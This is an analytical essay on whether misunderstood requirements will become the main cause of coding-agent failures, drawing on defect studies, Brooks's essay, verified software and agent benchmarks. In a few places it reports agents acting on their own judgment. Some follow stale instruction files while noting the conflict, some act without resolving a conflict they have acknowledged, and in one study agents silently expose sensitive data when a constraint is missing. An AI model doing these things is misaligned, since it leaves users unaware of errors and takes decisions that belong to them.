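| A new requirement | The operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
| A misunderstanding of an existing requirement | The documentation | 5 | 3 |
| A misunderstanding of an existing requirement | Nothing | 26 | 4 |

In testing, 80 of the 463 reports (17 percent) belonged to one of these groups, and 49 of the 80 involved a missing requirement. In the other 31, testers misunderstood requirements that were correct, a kind of mistake that is rarely counted. One tester, for example, thought a data channel gave the current value of a counter when it gave the highest value so far. The software was right in these 31 cases, so the figures don't show how often the programmers misread the same requirements.

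Many of the requirements discovered in testing involved timing or start-up, and came from interactions between software components or between software and hardware. In one case, a component had to wait for a motor to finish its first movement. An agent would have needed accurate descriptions of both to work this out in advance.

The requirements discovered in flight were harder to foresee. Lutz and Mikulski report in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* that 44 of the 189 critical reports led to changes in the onboard software. Of these changes, 15 corrected only the code, nine corrected the design, and 11 introduced new requirements. The other nine were of other kinds or lacked enough information to classify. The researchers were surprised that none of the 11 corrected an existing requirement that was wrong.

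Seven of the 11 dealt with rare events, such as a cloud of debris that interfered with how a spacecraft worked out its position. The other four compensated for hardware problems, including a damaged solar panel that could not unfold as planned. It seems unfair to call the original specification defective because a panel later broke. Excluding those four lowers missing requirements' share of the changes to requirements, design and code from 31 percent to 23 percent, or seven of 31.

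Lutz and Mikulski found it difficult to see how a better requirements process could have prevented these changes, but they recommended working through more hazards and unlikely scenarios before launch. A capable agent could work through far more scenarios than engineers have time for, so it might discover some requirements that nobody knows today. Someone would still have to judge whether each scenario was worth handling.

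Missing requirements can be common in ordinary products too. Lutz and Mikulski cite a study by Lauesen and Vinter, who examined 200 of the 800 defect reports available a few months after a product's release. About half involved requirements defects, and missing requirements were the most frequent cause. That share is far above the 5 to 20 percent that most of the usable defect counts support, but it comes from only one product.

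### Conflict

A hypothetical example shows how much reading can help a coding agent when two departments want different things. A company sells software by subscription. Its sales team asks for a button that lets customers delete their accounts with one click, because people hesitate to join a service that is hard to leave. The legal department requires the company to keep every invoice for seven years, and this rule is in a policy file stored with the code.

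An agent that reads only the request makes the button erase everything, including the invoices. It has misread the requirement, since the policy file was available. A more careful agent finds the file and can satisfy both departments, because sales cares about how easily customers can leave and legal cares about the invoices. The button can erase the customer's profile and messages and move the invoices to an archive that only the accountants can open.

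Now suppose sales has also promised customers that the company will keep nothing about them after they leave. No program can satisfy both departments. A good agent can explain the conflict precisely and list the options, such as withdrawing the promise or asking the lawyers for an exception. But reading the requirements better doesn't give the agent the right to decide whether the company breaks its promise or its own rule. If it picks a side without telling anyone, the program will be wrong for the other department.

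#### Instructions that contradict each other

Some contradictions don't reflect a disagreement between people. Many projects keep standing instructions for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports 16 confirmed cases of contradictory instructions in such files. One file has an instruction to put new components in `packages/ui/components` and, a few lines later, another to create them in `packages/components`. An agent could probably settle this alone by checking where the existing components are.

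An agent can notice a contradiction and still handle it badly. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. Without the paper's proposed one-sentence remedy, 90 percent of the agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4 percent followed the code. Claude Code reported the contradiction in 79 of its 80 runs, but 86 percent of its choices followed the file.

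Following the file is defensible, because people write such files for agents to obey. The report also lets the user correct the mistake, but only after the agent has written the code. *Strained Coherence* (2026) names a worse version of this, in which an agent explicitly acknowledges a conflict and then acts without resolving it. Gathering more information or arguing for one side counts as resolving it, so an agent that explains why it trusts the file does not clearly fit the definition.

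When instructions conflict, their order can determine which one an agent follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave mutually exclusive instructions to 14 open-weight models (ones anyone can download). When two such instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first between 72 and 95 percent of the time. When they were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23 to 63 percent of the time. The models had at most 122 billion parameters, so the largest current models may behave differently. But if an agent behaved like this with the sales and legal instructions, what it did with the invoices could depend on which department's line somebody had pasted in first.

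#### Agents that serve several people

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 give agents conflicting requests from different people, and fewer still involve programming. The three most relevant leave out the hardest case, in which the requests are incompatible and neither person outranks the other. Two supply a ranking, and the third uses only conflicts that have a solution.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, built 853 tasks, 427 of them in coding, in which the model must follow the highest-authority instruction among conflicting ones with up to 12 levels of authority. The tasks test whether the model can apply a ranking it has been given, but not whether it can recognise when the ranking is missing.

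Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on simulated office work. In one task, a chief executive might order a halt to development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue. The model being tested can see each person's authority and has to decide which requests to accept. The best models scored about 97 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both accepting invalid requests and refusing valid ones.

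Conflict also made the models worse at carrying out the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94 percent when the users' requests were compatible to 87 percent when they conflicted. The accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, fell from 86 to 62 percent. Yang and colleagues stress that they used a fixed hierarchy for the test and are not recommending it. In a real organisation, authority often depends on the subject. The legal department may have the final say on invoices but not on the design of a button.

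*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to ordinary programming. Two developers each give a request to their own agent, and both agents work on the same code. In 85 of the 155 pairs of requests, the obvious solutions clash. For example, one developer might want a function to return only selected fields while the other wants compact output, and both changes would use the same position in the function's list of inputs. Giving each option its own named input satisfies both developers. The researchers checked that every pair had a joint solution.

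When a single agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received both developers' requests, it solved 62 percent of the conflicting pairs. When two agents worked at the same time without knowing about each other, they solved only 16 percent, and the combined code typically satisfied just one developer. Each agent usually did what its own developer had asked, so reading that request more carefully would not have helped. Each agent's instructions omitted the other developer's request, which was in a separate conversation.

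Telling the agents that another agent existed did not help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. They often discussed the right parts of the code, but then read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and failed to follow it.

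## Does better coding raise the share of requirement failures?

As coding agents make fewer programming mistakes, requirement failures will make up a growing share of all failures only if they decline more slowly than the rest. That seems plausible, because better programming can't supply a fact that only the customer knows or settle a dispute between two departments, but it isn't obvious.

### Brooks's argument

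The computer scientist Frederick Brooks wrote in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that deciding precisely what to build is "the hardest single part of building a software system". He divided the difficulties of software into essence and accidents. The essence is working out a program's concepts, such as its data, its algorithms and how they fit together. The accidents are the difficulties of expressing those concepts in a form a machine can run.

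Brooks thought that the great advances of the past, such as high-level programming languages, had removed accidental work, and that the gains from doing so were limited. If accidental work takes up 40 percent of a project's time, eliminating it makes the project only about 1.7 times as fast. A tenfold gain is possible only if accidental work takes up at least nine tenths of the time, which Brooks doubted. Likewise, even a perfect mathematical proof about a program establishes only that the program meets its specification, and he considered the specification the hardest part. He also believed that clients can't fully specify a modern product until they have tried some versions of it.

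Several recent papers apply this argument to AI. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) uses Brooks's distinction to argue that human effort will shift towards understanding problems and checking results. *SLR-Eval* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is moving from writing code to designing specifications. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between what people want and what they have written down the "requirement gap". It argues that nobody can generally certify that this gap is closed, because people leave some wishes unspoken and discover others only when they see the program work.

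These arguments are mostly about where the work is hard, not where the failures come from. The hardest part of a job may cause few failures if people take enough care over it. Brooks's essence includes design as well as requirements, and agents now do much of the design themselves. He found it hard to imagine a general way of producing ordinary programs from a statement of the problem, but coding agents now do this routinely. Even if he is right that the remaining difficulties are essential, most of the remaining failures could be design failures.

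### When does the share rise?

Let *r*, *d* and *c* be the number of requirement, design and coding failures per task. Leaving aside knowing deviations, which most defect counts don't record, the requirement share is

*r* / (*r* + *d* + *c*).

Suppose a better agent multiplies requirement failures by *a*, and design and coding failures together by *b*. The new share is

*ar* / (*ar* + *b*(*d* + *c*)) = *r* / (*r* + (*b*/*a*)(*d* + *c*)).

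The share therefore rises only if *b* is smaller than *a*, meaning that requirement failures fall proportionally less than other failures. If both fall tenfold, the share does not change. The rate of requirement failures, *ar*, depends only on *a*, so it can fall while the share rises.

The formula also shows how far the other failures must fall before requirement failures become the majority. If requirement failures stay constant and start at 20 percent of all failures, the others must fall more than fourfold. If they start at 5 percent, the others must fall more than 19-fold. The human defect counts support a starting share in this range, so even a large improvement in programming might not make requirement failures the majority.

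### A worked example from Capers Jones

Capers Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, gives what he describes as approximate US averages from more than 13,000 projects. He counts defects per function point, a unit of program size based on what the program does for its users rather than on its lines of code.

| Origin | Defects introduced | Defects delivered | Removed before delivery |
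|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1.00 | 0.23 | 77% |
| Design | 1.25 | 0.19 | 85% |
| Coding | 1.75 | 0.09 | 95% |
| Documents | 0.60 | 0.12 | 80% |
| Bad fixes | 0.40 | 0.12 | 70% |

Requirements account for 45 percent of the delivered defects in the first three rows. The next table shows how that share changes under different improvements.

| Improvement | Requirements | Design | Coding | Requirement share |
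|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 45% |
| Coding defects fall tenfold | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.009 | 54% |
| Design and coding defects fall tenfold | 0.23 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 89% |
| Same, and requirements defects halve | 0.115 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 80% |
| All three fall tenfold | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 45% |
| Requirements defects fall tenfold, the others halve | 0.023 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 14% |

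Better coding alone makes little difference to the requirement share. Eliminating all coding defects would raise it only from 45 to 55 percent, because few of them reach the customer. Improving design as well has a much larger effect. If design and coding defects fell tenfold and requirements defects halved, the share would rise to 80 percent, even though customers would receive half as many requirements defects.

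The result also depends on which other defects count as failures. With document defects and bad fixes included, requirements defects start at 31 percent of delivered defects. Their share rises to 34 percent if coding defects fall tenfold and to 46 percent if design defects do too, so it stays below half in both cases.

Requirements defects made up 25 percent of the requirements, design and coding defects that people introduced, and 45 percent of those left in the delivered software. Their share rose because developers removed 95 percent of coding defects but only 77 percent of requirements defects. If developers had removed 95 percent of both, requirements defects would have been 15 percent of those delivered. An agent that tests its own code could also raise the share of requirements failures, since its tests catch programming mistakes more easily than misunderstandings.

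#### Can Jones's numbers be trusted?

The software tester Michael Bolton examined where these figures came from in Developsense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)*. Jones calls the number of defects introduced the "defect potential". Bolton found that a 1997 book defined this as the sum of all defects found, but by 2008 the definition had become the "probable number" found. He could not find an explanation of how Jones derived the numbers. Jones had acknowledged that such data were "clearly biased" because few companies tracked defects precisely enough.

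Bolton also compared slides from Jones's presentations between 2000 and 2013, several of which were titled as the state of the art in a particular year. The numbers in the table of US averages never changed. Software development changed so much in those years that identical averages are hard to believe. The table in the 2011 article is labeled "circa 2011", but its figure of 1.25 for design defects is the same as the one Bolton quotes from a 2002 slide.

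Jones's figures therefore illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence about the actual shares. It is plausible that requirements defects survive testing more often than coding defects, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

In Perry and Stieg's AT&T survey, requirements faults start from a lower share, 14.5 percent of the total for requirements, design and coding. A tenfold fall in coding faults would raise that share to 28 percent, and if design faults also fell tenfold, it would reach 63 percent. The share rises, as it does with Jones's figures, but this time better coding alone does not bring it close to a majority.

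### What happened when organisations improved

The closest historical test is Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter's *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, a study of 7,545 defects in a 7.7-million-line inventory management system that one company developed over twenty years. During that time the company rose through the Capability Maturity Model, which rates how disciplined an organisation's development process is, from level 1, where people mostly improvise, to level 5, where they measure their work and continually improve it.

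Before each project began, the company rated how clear the project's requirements were on a five-point scale, and the customer did its own analysis. The two met to resolve any differences. They also agreed on how severe each defect was. A defect was severe if it crashed the program or made an important function fail.

Harter and colleagues then estimated how likely a defect was to be severe at each level, adjusting for each project's size, complexity and clarity of requirements.

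| Defects and projects | Severe at level 1 | Severe at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Found before delivery, clearer requirements | 64.0% | 46.6% |
| Found before delivery, less clear requirements | 63.2% | 59.0% |
| Found in use, clearer requirements | 77.8% | 23.6% |
| Found in use, less clear requirements | 82.0% | 28.9% |

Before delivery, better processes reduced the severe share by 17 percentage points where requirements were clearer, but by only 4 points where they were less clear. We would expect this if good engineering can't make up for not knowing what to build.

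But the pattern disappeared once the software was in use. The severe share then fell by more than 50 points in both groups, with no statistically significant difference between them. Harter and colleagues suggest that by this stage the benefits of good processes may have accumulated enough to outweigh the effect of unclear requirements.

The study's evidence is also weaker for defects found before delivery than for those found in use. Before delivery, process level had almost no direct correlation with severity, and the benefit of better processes was statistically significant only when it was allowed to vary in the model with size, complexity and clarity. For defects found in use, the benefit was large and appeared in every version of the model that included process level. So the study found that unclear requirements hindered improvement only where the overall improvement was small and hard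 to detect.

Even a clear result would not have answered the question, because the study measured how severe defects were, not what caused them. A severe defect in a project with unclear requirements may still be a coding mistake. The percentages also give the share of defects that were severe, not the number. And a better development process differs from better programming because it includes reviews of the requirements.

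Harter and colleagues also cite an earlier programme at Hewlett-Packard that aimed to reduce defects tenfold. After nine years the company had cut defect density (defects per unit of code) sixfold, but critical and serious defects only 2.5-fold. If the two figures are comparable, the share of defects that were critical or serious rose to 2.4 times its original level.

The two figures may not be comparable, though. The company had set its goal for serious defects as a number, not a density. If it was shipping 2.4 times as much code by the end, a sixfold fall in the density of serious defects would mean a 2.5-fold fall in their number. The available data don't show which explanation is right.

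Jones, cited by Harter and colleagues, also found that the most severe errors generally came from requirements and the next most severe from design. If severity indicates origin in this way, the Hewlett-Packard figures suggest that requirements and design caused a larger share of defects as quality improved, while the figures from Harter and colleagues suggest a smaller share. The historical evidence therefore doesn't clearly support the idea that requirement failures come to dominate as software gets better.

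### When proofs remove the coding faults

Formally verified software offers a more direct test. Its developers write a mathematical specification, and a program called a verifier checks a proof that the code meets it. If the proof is sound, the code it covers has no implementation bugs relative to the specification, so researchers can examine what still goes wrong.

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research systems that coordinate several computers over a network. In more than eight months of searching, they found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules the computers follow to coordinate. Mature systems without proofs had many protocol bugs.

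They did find 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools, and only two (12.5 percent) were in specifications. One of these specifications didn't guarantee that a request would take effect exactly once if the network duplicated a message.

However, many of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from mistaken assumptions about the software's environment. One server assumed that a single operating system call would return a client's whole message, so it crashed when only part of the message had arrived. Another assumed that the network never lost messages. Krentsel and colleagues would call this a "model gap", a difference between the conditions that developers assume and those in which the program runs. But coping with partial and lost messages could also be considered an implicit requirement.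 If all 11 bugs count as requirement failures on this basis, the share rises from two to 13 of the 16, so the answer again depends mainly on how requirement failures are defined.

Coding agents can now write verified software too. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced security software for which a prover checked 49,280 conditions, but some defects survived. In an encryption program, an agent used two bits for each number it encoded, which was right for the smallest version of the method but wrong for the larger ones. In a secure remote login program, the agent put two fields in the wrong order when it calculated the keys.

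For both programs, the proofs established only that the code would not fail while running, for example by reading beyond the end of a list. They did not establish that it calculated the right result. Either defect could therefore have been a simple coding slip that no proof had checked for, although Philipp presents the encoding defect as a correct proof of a wrong specification. The public standards specified the right answer in both cases, so the agents didn't lack the information.

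### Stronger models may understand requests better

The main objection to Brooks's argument is that the same improvements may make agents better at both programming and understanding requirements. To find the cause of a bug, an agent has to read unfamiliar code and work out what its programmers intended. It needs the same skills to discover that a request about TSV files should leave CSV files alone. If so, requirement failures might fall as fast as implementation bugs, or faster.

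The rate of requirement failures per task has probably fallen a great deal on at least one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which gives agents real issue reports from software projects and runs tests on their patches. According to *SLR-Eval*, the best success rate there rose from 4.4 percent to 97 percent by September 2026. The best agent therefore has requirement failures in at most 3 of every 100 tasks, counting only failures the tests detect. Even if requirement failures made up only 5 percent of failures at the start, they occurred in almost 5 of every 100 tasks. Their share of all failures could have risen or fallen.

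Experiments with unclear requests give the objection some support. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) made the descriptions of short programming exercises ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Success rates generally fell by 20 to 40 percentage points, but they tended to fall less for larger models than for smaller ones.

These exercises asked for single functions, so no surrounding code could clarify an unclear description. In one exercise, the original description asked for the volume of a triangular prism. When the word "triangular" was missing, a model wrote a function that expected the user to supply the area of the base, which is a sensible answer to the altered request. A stronger model might guess the intended shape more often, but it couldn't determine the shape from the description.

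#### Failures that better reading can't prevent

Models can't always guess requirements that exist only in somebody's head. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) compares complete prompts in mathematics, medicine and coding with versions that leave out information. The complete prompts did 11 to 95 percentage points better, and automatic methods for improving the prompts did not close the gap. The paper concludes that a model can't recover a missing specification without the user.

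More effort doesn't necessarily help either. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous information. When information was missing, the agents used more tokens (the units of text that models process) but still succeeded less often. Their completion rate fell by 57 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but by only 2 points when a constraint was unclear. With an unclear constraint, the agents usually finished the task but broke the constraint they hadn't received, most often by exposing sensitive data. An agent that finishes this way may not alert the user to the problem, as one that stops for lack of information would.

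Better reading therefore probably can't reduce requirement failures below some minimum rate, unless the agent also asks questions. If implementation bugs have no such minimum, requirement failures will eventually make up most failures. But they will mostly come from defective requests rather than misreadings.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and fails 400, and 80 of those are requirement failures. In 30 of the 80, the agent lacked a fact that only the customer knew, and in the other 50 it misread an adequate request. Its successor makes a tenth as many errors in everything it can do alone, so misreadings fall from 50 to 5 and failures of other kinds fall from 320 to 32, but all 30 failures that depend on the customer remain.

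| | First agent | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | 400 | 67 |
| Defective requests | 30 (7.5%) | 30 (45%) |
| Misreadings | 50 (12.5%) | 5 (7.5%) |
| All requirement failures | 80 (20%) | 35 (52%) |

Most failures are now requirement failures, as Brooks might have expected, but misreadings have become a smaller share of failures. The rate of requirement failures has also fallen by more than half.

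### Stronger agents may get larger and vaguer tasks

This example keeps the tasks the same, but people may give a better agent harder work. Someone who once asked an agent to fix one function may now ask for a whole feature in one sentence, leaving the agent to make many more decisions about what the user wants.

Suppose a task involves five such decisions, and the agent gets each one wrong 2 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the agent will misunderstand something in about 10 percent of tasks. A better agent might be wrong only 1 percent of the time but get tasks with 50 decisions. It would then misunderstand something in about 40 percent of its tasks, even though it is half as likely to get each decision wrong.

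Larger tasks also create more opportunities for design and coding mistakes. Brooks thought complexity grows much faster than a program's size. Jones reports about two defects per function point in the best small projects and about seven in the worst large ones, although he doesn't break this difference down by the defects' origin. A larger task with equally detailed instructions should therefore have more failures of every kind, and the share due to requirements could rise or fall. Vaguer instructions are more likely to raise that share, because they leave the agent more decisions about what to build without necessarily making the code harder to write.

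| What changes | Requirement failures per task | Requirement share |
|---|---|---|
| Agents program better but understand requests no better | Steady | Rises |
| Programming and understanding improve equally | Falls | Steady |
| Understanding improves faster than programming | Falls | Falls |
| Tasks become larger, with equally detailed requests | Rises | Uncertain |
| Requests become vaguer | Rises | Rises |

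Several of these changes may happen together. Giving old and new models the same tasks can show whether understanding improves as fast as programming, but not whether people's requests change. Records of real work include both effects, but the two are hard to separate.

### Comparisons between models

Some programming mistakes have clearly become rare. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports syntax errors in 27 percent of GPT-4's outputs but only 1 percent of those from Claude Opus 4.5. But Brooks had dismissed syntax errors as "fuzz" compared with conceptual errors, so their decline is little evidence of what will replace them.

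As agents improve, simple mistakes may be giving way to other programming mistakes rather than to misread requirements. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on writing backend code, which runs on a server. The small model Qwen3-8B failed 76 times because a file or folder was not where it should have been, compared with 19 times for GPT-5. GPT-5's failures more often involved faulty logic. But that category describes the code, so it could include programs that correctly implemented a misread requirement, much like Glass's "omitted logic".

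*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) seems to contradict the predicted shift. It gives agents a series of requests that build on, correct or replace earlier ones. The weakest agents failed mostly by missing requirements. The strongest agents more often broke something that had worked before, which accounted for 18 percent of their failures in the later rounds. This is partly because weak agents failed too early to reach the rounds where other kinds of failure were possible. The benchmark also has no category for ordinary programming mistakes, so agents may have understood some of the "missed" requirements but failed to implement them.

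The measured share varies widely with the benchmark. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026), which presents SWE-RPG, reports that requirement failures account for 24.5 to 46 percent of most agents' runs, more than any other kind of failure. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which gives ten models long chains of requests on the same code, finds that missed requirements caused a much smaller share, from 8 percent of failures for GPT-6.1 to 21 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The share stayed between 13 and 15 percent as the chains went on, even though the agents had more earlier work to take into account.

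## At which stage do coding agents fail on benchmarks?

Researchers read the records of failed runs and look for the step at which each one went wrong. They trace more failures to errors in understanding the task or planning the change than to errors in writing the code. In three such studies, misread requirements account for between 29 percent and perhaps 60 percent of failures. The figure depends heavily on the scaffold and on how researchers distinguish a misread requirement from a bad plan.

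### Requirements that the request left out

SWE-RPG, the benchmark with the OpenRefine example, is the most direct attempt to separate the stages. In August 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported results for three scaffolds (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode), each with the same six models. Every combination attempted 163 tasks twice, for a total of nearly 5,900 runs.

To locate a failure, the researchers first needed an answer key for the steps before coding. They interviewed ten experienced engineers about what developers need to know before they start and which omissions most often lead to wrong programs. Agents running GPT-5.4 then compared each original request with the change the project's developers eventually made, and listed what the request had left unsaid as questions and answers. Another agent wrote a plan for the change. To test the plan, a coding agent followed each step, and an evaluator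 checked whether the result behaved the same way as the developers' code. Two of the researchers reviewed every item. The average task had 4.5 unstated points and a plan of about two steps.

For each failed run, GPT-5.6 Sol used the agent's record and the answer key to label the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong. Its label matched the one people had agreed on for 46 of 50 sampled failures.

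The agents solved 31.5 percent of the tasks. Requirement failures occurred in 24.5 to 46.0 percent of runs, code-generation failures in 7.4 to 37.4 percent, and planning failures in 5.5 to 17.8 percent, depending on the combination of model and scaffold.

These are percentages of all runs, including successful ones. In the same paper, 46.7 percent of all runs failed at either requirements or planning. If planning failures averaged between 5.5 and 17.8 percent of runs, requirement failures averaged between 29 and 41 percent. Since 68.5 percent of runs failed, requirement failures made up an estimated 42 to 60 percent of failures.

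The judge recorded only the earliest deviation in each run, which raises the share of requirement failures. An agent that missed an unstated requirement and also wrote faulty code counts as a requirement failure, even though the run would still have failed if the agent had understood the requirement.

The benchmark's definition of a requirement is also broad. Only about 40 percent of the unstated points concern what the software should do or business rules. The others concern technical context, interfaces, code structure and naming, and the exact meaning of data structures. The agents were weakest on some of these. With Codex, they covered about 42 percent of the points on code structure and on data, while all three scaffolds did best on the request's intent and scope. Perry and Stieg's respondents at AT&T might well have called a missed naming convention or data format a design fault.

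### The effect of the scaffold

The same model can fail for very different reasons in different scaffolds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved about as many tasks in Codex as in Claude Code, but its failures in the two scaffolds had different causes.

| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | In Codex | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 40.5% of runs | 39.3% of runs |
| Requirement failures | 26.4% of runs | 40.5% of runs |
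| Code-generation failures | 23.9% of runs | 7.4% of runs |
| Planning and other failures | 9.2% of runs | 12.8% of runs |
| Requirement share of failures | 44% | 67% |

With the same model, requirement failures are a minority of all failures in one scaffold and two thirds in the other. Anyone who compares an old model in one scaffold with a new model in another could easily mistake the effect of the scaffold for progress in programming.

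The scaffold may change what the agent does, for example by leading it to test its code more or search the repository less. But some of the difference could come from the labelling. A requirement label hides any later coding mistake in the same run, so a judge who finds more early misreadings will record fewer coding failures.

The judge's findings also depend on what the record contains. Averaged over the six models, Claude Code's records covered 79.7 percent of the points about where to edit, while OpenCode's covered only 43.8 percent. Yet OpenCode solved slightly more tasks, 33.0 percent against 32.8 percent. If OpenCode's agents had been that much worse at finding where to edit, they should have solved fewer tasks, so they may simply have written less down. An agent that explains itself at length gives the judge more chances to notice a misreading.

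### Is a faulty strategy a bug or a misreading?

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses human-labelled failures. The researchers had Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 each attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified three times. These were leading models at the end of 2025, but newer ones now solve nearly all of that benchmark, so the results describe an older generation. All three ran in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line.

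The models succeeded in 657 of 900 attempts. Three of the researchers examined the 243 failures by comparing each patch with the developers' own and reading the agent's record step by step. Each failure got one label, for the earliest mistake that decided the outcome.

| Stage | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 71 | 29.2% |
| Finding the code to change | 17 | 7.0% |
| Strategy and logic | 90 | 37.0% |
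| Implementation and execution | 4 | 1.6% |
| Validation and test constraints | 61 | 25.1% |

The 1.6 percent covers only trouble with tools, so it doesn't show that implementation bugs have almost disappeared. In one case, GPT-5 found the cause of a bug and planned the right fix, but it wrote a malformed editing command. The command reported success without changing the file. When the tests still failed, the agent rejected its plan as wrong and switched to a worse one.

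Ordinary programming mistakes are in other rows. In one task, the astronomy library astropy was wrongly converting a compact type of decimal number to a larger one. Claude wrote a rule that left decimal and complex numbers alone but converted everything else, including true/false values, and this broke a feature that had worked before. Jiang and colleagues put this apparent implementation bug under validation because the existing tests exposed it. They judge that in another 40 of the 61 failures in that row, the tests rejected a reasonable patch.

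Failures in the largest row, strategy and logic, are the hardest to classify as misread requirements or not. These agents found the right code but changed it incorrectly, which can happen whether or not they understood the task.

On a task for Sphinx, a program that builds documentation, GPT-5 had to trigger an event whenever one file includes another. It copied more than 100 lines from another library into Sphinx and modified them, whereas the developers had added a small wrapper around an existing function. GPT-5 seems to have interpreted the requirement correctly but chosen a poor design, so its failure is closest to an implementation bug.

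Another astropy task asked for custom header rows when writing tables in a particular text format. Claude got the writing to work, but the code for reading such tables still treated a fixed line as the start of the data, so the program crashed when it read its own output. The request mentioned only writing. Claude may never have considered reading, in which case it missed an implicit requirement that it could have found in the code, or it may have thought the existing reading code would still work, which would be a programming mistake.

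Jiang and colleagues count the table as a failure of strategy, but they count a very similar case as a failure of understanding. In that case, the task was to stop Django's development server from sending a page's content in reply to a HEAD request, which asks only for the headers. Gemini removed the content but not the header giving its length, which the developers' patch also removes. In both cases, the agent made the change the request named but missed a related one.

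In a third kind of case, the label can miss a difference of interpretation. Pylint, which checks Python code, was supposed to follow a standard for where programs keep their files. GPT-5 wrote a Linux-specific path into the code, and the researchers labelled this as hardcoding. But GPT-5 had also chosen the folder for application data, while the developers chose the one for cached files. This disagreement about what the files are for would remain even if the path worked on every system.

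The researchers' counts for each model imply that between 46 and 58 of the 90 strategy failures were partial fixes like the one for tables. The share of failures that count as requirement failures therefore depends on which strategy failures one includes.

| What counts as a requirement failure | Share of the 243 failures |
|---|---|
| Understanding the problem only | 29% |
| Understanding plus partial fixes | 48 to 53% |
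| Understanding plus all of strategy and logic | 66% |

The last figure is too high because it includes cases like the Sphinx rewrite, as well as some partial fixes where the agent knew the requirement but overlooked something. A share between 30 and 50 percent seems more reasonable.

Even the 71 failures of understanding are not all misreadings of an adequate request. In 27, a suggestion in the request or an old note in the code misled the agent. For example, the person who reported a bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, suggested keeping certain thresholds at or below 1 as a possible workaround. Gemini based its fix on that suggestion, but the developers instead set the first threshold to infinity, as the mathematics required. Gemini should have checked the suggestion, but the person who made it also contributed to the failure. Some of the other 44 failures were on tasks that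 depended on rules of the field that were in neither the request nor the code, so an agent that didn't know them would have had to look them up elsewhere.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because each model tried every task three times. Gemini's 82 failures came from 31 tasks. Suggestions and old notes misled each of the three models nine times, as would happen if the same three tasks had misled every model on every attempt. A few unusual tasks could therefore shift the shares by several percentage points.

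### When the requirements are written down

Both benchmarks use requests that leave out information. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed much of that difficulty in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*. They chose 50 recent Python packages, had a model draft a requirements document from each finished program, and had people correct the drafts. The agent had to write the whole program from scratch using this document. The original packages averaged 19 files and about 2,000 lines of code, and ten of the projects had 546 requirements in total.

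The agents used Gemini 2.5 Pro or the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have long since surpassed. The best setup met 53.5 percent of the requirements. Zeng and colleagues sampled 1,000 unmet requirements from the Gemini 2.5 Pro runs to learn what went wrong. A model suggested labels and people revised them.

Each failed requirement got two labels, one for what was wrong with the program and one for the cause. Under the first label, the feature was absent in 32.4 percent of cases, partly built in 18.1 percent, and built but wrong in 34.1 percent. The other 15.3 percent failed because they depended on something else that was broken. The paper's text gives 21.7 percent for partly built features, but only the 18.1 percent in its table brings the total to about 100.

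The 34.1 percent looks like a measure of implementation bugs, but the second set of labels shows otherwise.

| Cause | Share of unmet requirements |
|---|---|
| The agent overlooked the requirement | 27.9% |
| The agent misunderstood or oversimplified it | 22.2% |
| Another feature it depended on had failed | 21.0% |
| The agent handled only the main case | 12.5% |
| The agent's own tests were too weak | 5.7% |
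| An early design decision made it impossible | 5.6% |
| The task was technically too hard | 3.2% |
| The agent lost track of it during the work | 1.9% |

Technical difficulty explains only 3.2 percent, so most of the features that behaved wrongly must have had some other cause, often a misunderstanding. But no label describes an agent that understood a simple requirement and made a coding mistake. Such mistakes must be counted under other labels, perhaps weak tests, and some may be counted as misunderstandings.

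With that reservation, overlooked and misunderstood requirements make up half of the total, or 63 percent excluding features that failed only because another feature did. The requirements were in the document the agent received, so nearly all of these failures are misreadings rather than defective requests. They are the best support among these studies for the literal version of the claim that agents fail by misreading.

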